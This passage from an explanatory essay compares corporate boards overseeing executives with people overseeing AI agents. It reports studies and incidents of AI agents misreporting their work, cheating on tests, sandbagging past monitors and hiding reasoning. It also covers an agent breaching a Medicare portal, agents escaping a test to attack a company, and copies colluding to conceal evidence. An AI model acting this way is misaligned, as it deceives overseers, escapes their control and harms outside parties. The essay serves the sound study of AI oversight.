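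These mathematical results describe the best possible behavior, and they don't show that any existing system avoids shutdown for this reason. The game lasts one round, the human is rational, and the AI loses nothing by asking the human. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They argue that it matters if an AI bypasses a human, even to give both of them a better result, because the payoff in the model may leave out things the human cares about, and a human who has been bypassed can't correct the omission.

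### How good is the evidence?

In the put-option example, the power to dismiss was worth nothing when no available evidence could change the board's mind. The same arithmetic applies to someone deciding whether to stop an AI agent. Researchers have to find out how much an agent's report reveals, and several groups tested this in 2026.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review a set of files, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed to have completed the review or didn't mention the gap.

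These figures allow a rough estimate of how little a manager learns from a report that mentions no gap. If every model skipped files at the average rate, and every complete review produced such a report, the report would lower the chance that the agent had skipped a file from 68% to between 56% and 67%.

Agents' admissions of failure look more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build and improve other agents, and compared their final reports with records of what they had done. Nine reports that claimed the work was complete contradicted the records, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did. In one case, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases, but it had never run that version of the program.

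A board has similar reasons to trust a chief executive who admits that a strategy has failed more than one who calls it a success. But 21 reports are a small sample, and an agent could in principle understate its abilities, like the sandbagging chief executive in Meng's model.

Even an accurate report may leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. Any summary has to leave things out. More worryingly, the reports covered no less in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer couldn't use a thin report as a warning. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended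 to resemble the plan instead of the work.

Checking whether a task succeeded won't catch every inaccurate report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed or give a wrong technical explanation. A developer who later acts on that explanation may do damage.

Researchers have therefore given the first lesson from boards a fair test with AI agents, at least in coding and document review. They chose these tasks partly because they could check the answers. They know much less about how agents report on work that is hard to check, where overseers depend on reports most.

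### What does the threat of stopping do to reports?

A chief executive may hide bad news for fear of dismissal, but none of these studies tested whether the prospect of being shut down makes an AI agent's reports less candid.

Training offers a closer parallel, and it doesn't require the system to fear anything. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. If they penalize every report that admits failure, the system will admit failure less often, whether or not it fails less. If they penalize only the misbehavior they detect, the system may behave better, or its misbehavior may become harder to detect.

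METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, considered this problem in June 2026 after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) reports that Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the task ruled out, more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

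The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It also warned that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

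METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating and attempts at concealment were fairly easy to see, because if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones too. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

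This became a practical question with the next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with it on 3 September, reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it keeps more closely to what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. But OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use that reasoning.

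The drop in flags is, by itself, ambiguous in the same way as the 1% dismissal rate that reassured John Stumpf at Wells Fargo. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of tasks and monitors catch half of these cases, so they flag 2% of tasks. If they flag 1% of its successor's tasks, the successor may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave just as often while the monitors catch only a quarter of the cases.

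OpenAI has other evidence for the first explanation, including separate tests of whether Astra respects security limits. Its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it does in ordinary use. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, so some poor results may be deliberate. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

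Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how much of the known misbehavior the monitors catch. METR's guidance on risk assessment, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. For now, the risk is plausible and METR takes it seriously, but the drop in flags for Astra neither confirms it nor rules it out.

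### Logs, outside testers and Australian Medicare

An AI agent usually leaves a detailed log of its actions, which no chief executive does. The studies of agents' reports relied on such logs to find the contradictions. If the agent can't alter the log, overseers have an independent and remarkably complete channel of information about what it did.

A full log may also make honest reports easier to obtain. In Ferreira and Li's model, a board that can discover a problem for itself gets no more information from the chief executive than one that can't, because it can't write a contract that penalizes withholding information. But a developer with a full log can compare it with the agent's report and penalize mismatches. This would work best for omissions that are easy to check, and an agent could still learn to be accurate only about those.

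But a log helps overseers only if somebody reads it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

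The evidence had presumably existed since June, but OpenAI couldn't act on it until the review found it. Checking for unauthorized access as it happened might have shortened that delay, but more logging alone wouldn't have.

The Australian government then had to wait for OpenAI, much as OpenAI had waited for its own review. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company emailed the responsible agency's public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the first access. OpenAI said it had spent the time since its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The agency's staff checked the mailbox once a day and took the portal offline on 15 September.

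Outsiders can test an AI system directly, although they usually need the developer's permission. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR said this review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

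This is close to the position of company auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The investigators may be honest, but the company decides what they look at. The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own alignment tests on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A rival has little reason to overlook faults, but this exercise also took place only because both companies agreed to it.

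Australia plans to rely less on such agreements. In November 2026, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, including a deadline for companies to report harm caused by their AI systems and a regulator that can evaluate models itself. The government plans to put these measures into legislation in 2027, and for now companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that under the planned rules, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Like severance pay, this protection gives those who deliver bad news less to lose. However, it applies to developers and doesn't change the reports they get from their own agents.

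The case for independent channels rests on direct evidence as well as the analogy with boards. Researchers have repeatedly caught false reports by comparing them with logs. It is much less clear whether outside evaluators improve AI developers' behavior, because few such arrangements have existed for long.

### Can the overseer stop the system in time?

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman but had to reinstate him when most of the staff threatened to leave. That threat was their main obstacle, and an engineer who stops one test run of an AI agent doesn't face it, because the agent has no loyal staff and stopping the run causes almost no disruption.

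It may be harder to withdraw a system that thousands of businesses use every day, because their work would stop and the developer would lose income and perhaps customers. An overseer expecting these losses would reasonably want stronger evidence before acting, as a board does when its staff might walk out, though this is only an analogy. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns days after the attacks on Australian systems became public, which shows that a developer can hold back a model before its release, when few people depend on it.

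Timing matters more with AI agents than with chief executives. A board that dismisses someone a year late at least prevents the following year's mistakes. The agent that entered the Medicare portal did so between about four and five in the morning, so by August OpenAI could only investigate and try to prevent a repeat. For short tasks, the power to stop an agent is useful only if overseers monitor the work as it happens. OpenAI says it now monitors for misaligned behavior whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which uses significant computing power.

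The off-switch game adds another condition, which is that the human can stop the AI only if the AI waits. A written policy telling an agent to ask first is weaker than a system that stops it from proceeding without approval. But requiring approval for every step would take so much time that people might stop reading the requests, like directors given a 150-page risk report.

### Where AI systems differ from chief executives

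Developers can run an AI system on the same task hundreds of times, whereas a board can't put a chief executive through the same crisis again to find out whether the first result was luck. If a system misbehaves in 1% of runs, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Developers can also plant errors in advance and count how many the system reports, as the researchers did in the tests of overclaiming.

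These tests are informative only if the system behaves the same way outside them. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation. A chief executive may also behave better when directors visit the factory, but can't keep that up for ten years. Developers therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, so they still depend on logs and monitoring.

Overseers can also look inside an AI system, which no board can do with a chief executive. The chain of thought is the easiest part to read, but the results for Astra show it may become less useful from one model to the next.

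Directors mostly have to accept a chief executive's aims and use pay to make those aims matter less, while AI developers try to shape a model's aims through training. OpenAI credits Astra's better behavior partly to changes in the training data and in how the company graded the model's work. If training produces good aims, the model has less to hide and developers have less need to threaten it. But developers have to judge those aims from behavior that the same training produced, so a good score on a test that resembles the training is weak evidence of success.

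Severance pay has no clear equivalent for AI systems, because nobody knows how to compensate one for being shut down, or whether the idea makes sense. The nearest substitute is to reward honest admissions of failure during training, but it has the problem that Inderst and Mueller found with severance. If admitting failure earned nearly as much reward as succeeding, the system would have less reason to try. A developer can partly avoid this by rewarding reports for matching the logs, whether the news is good or bad. This proposal is based on an analogy, and these studies don't test it.

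Directors have different careers and blind spots, so two who independently notice a problem are more convincing than one. Copies of an AI model come from the same training and may share the same faults, so approval of a fourth copy's report by three others may be little stronger evidence than approval by one. Copies may also work together. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehavior, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board.

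A different model, a human reviewer or a simple automatic check of the log is less likely than a copy to share the original system's faults. Copies do have one advantage for the overseer. A board learns very little about the next chief executive by dismissing a bad one, but a fault in one copy is probably present in all of them, so an engineer who finds it can look for it, and perhaps correct it, in the others.
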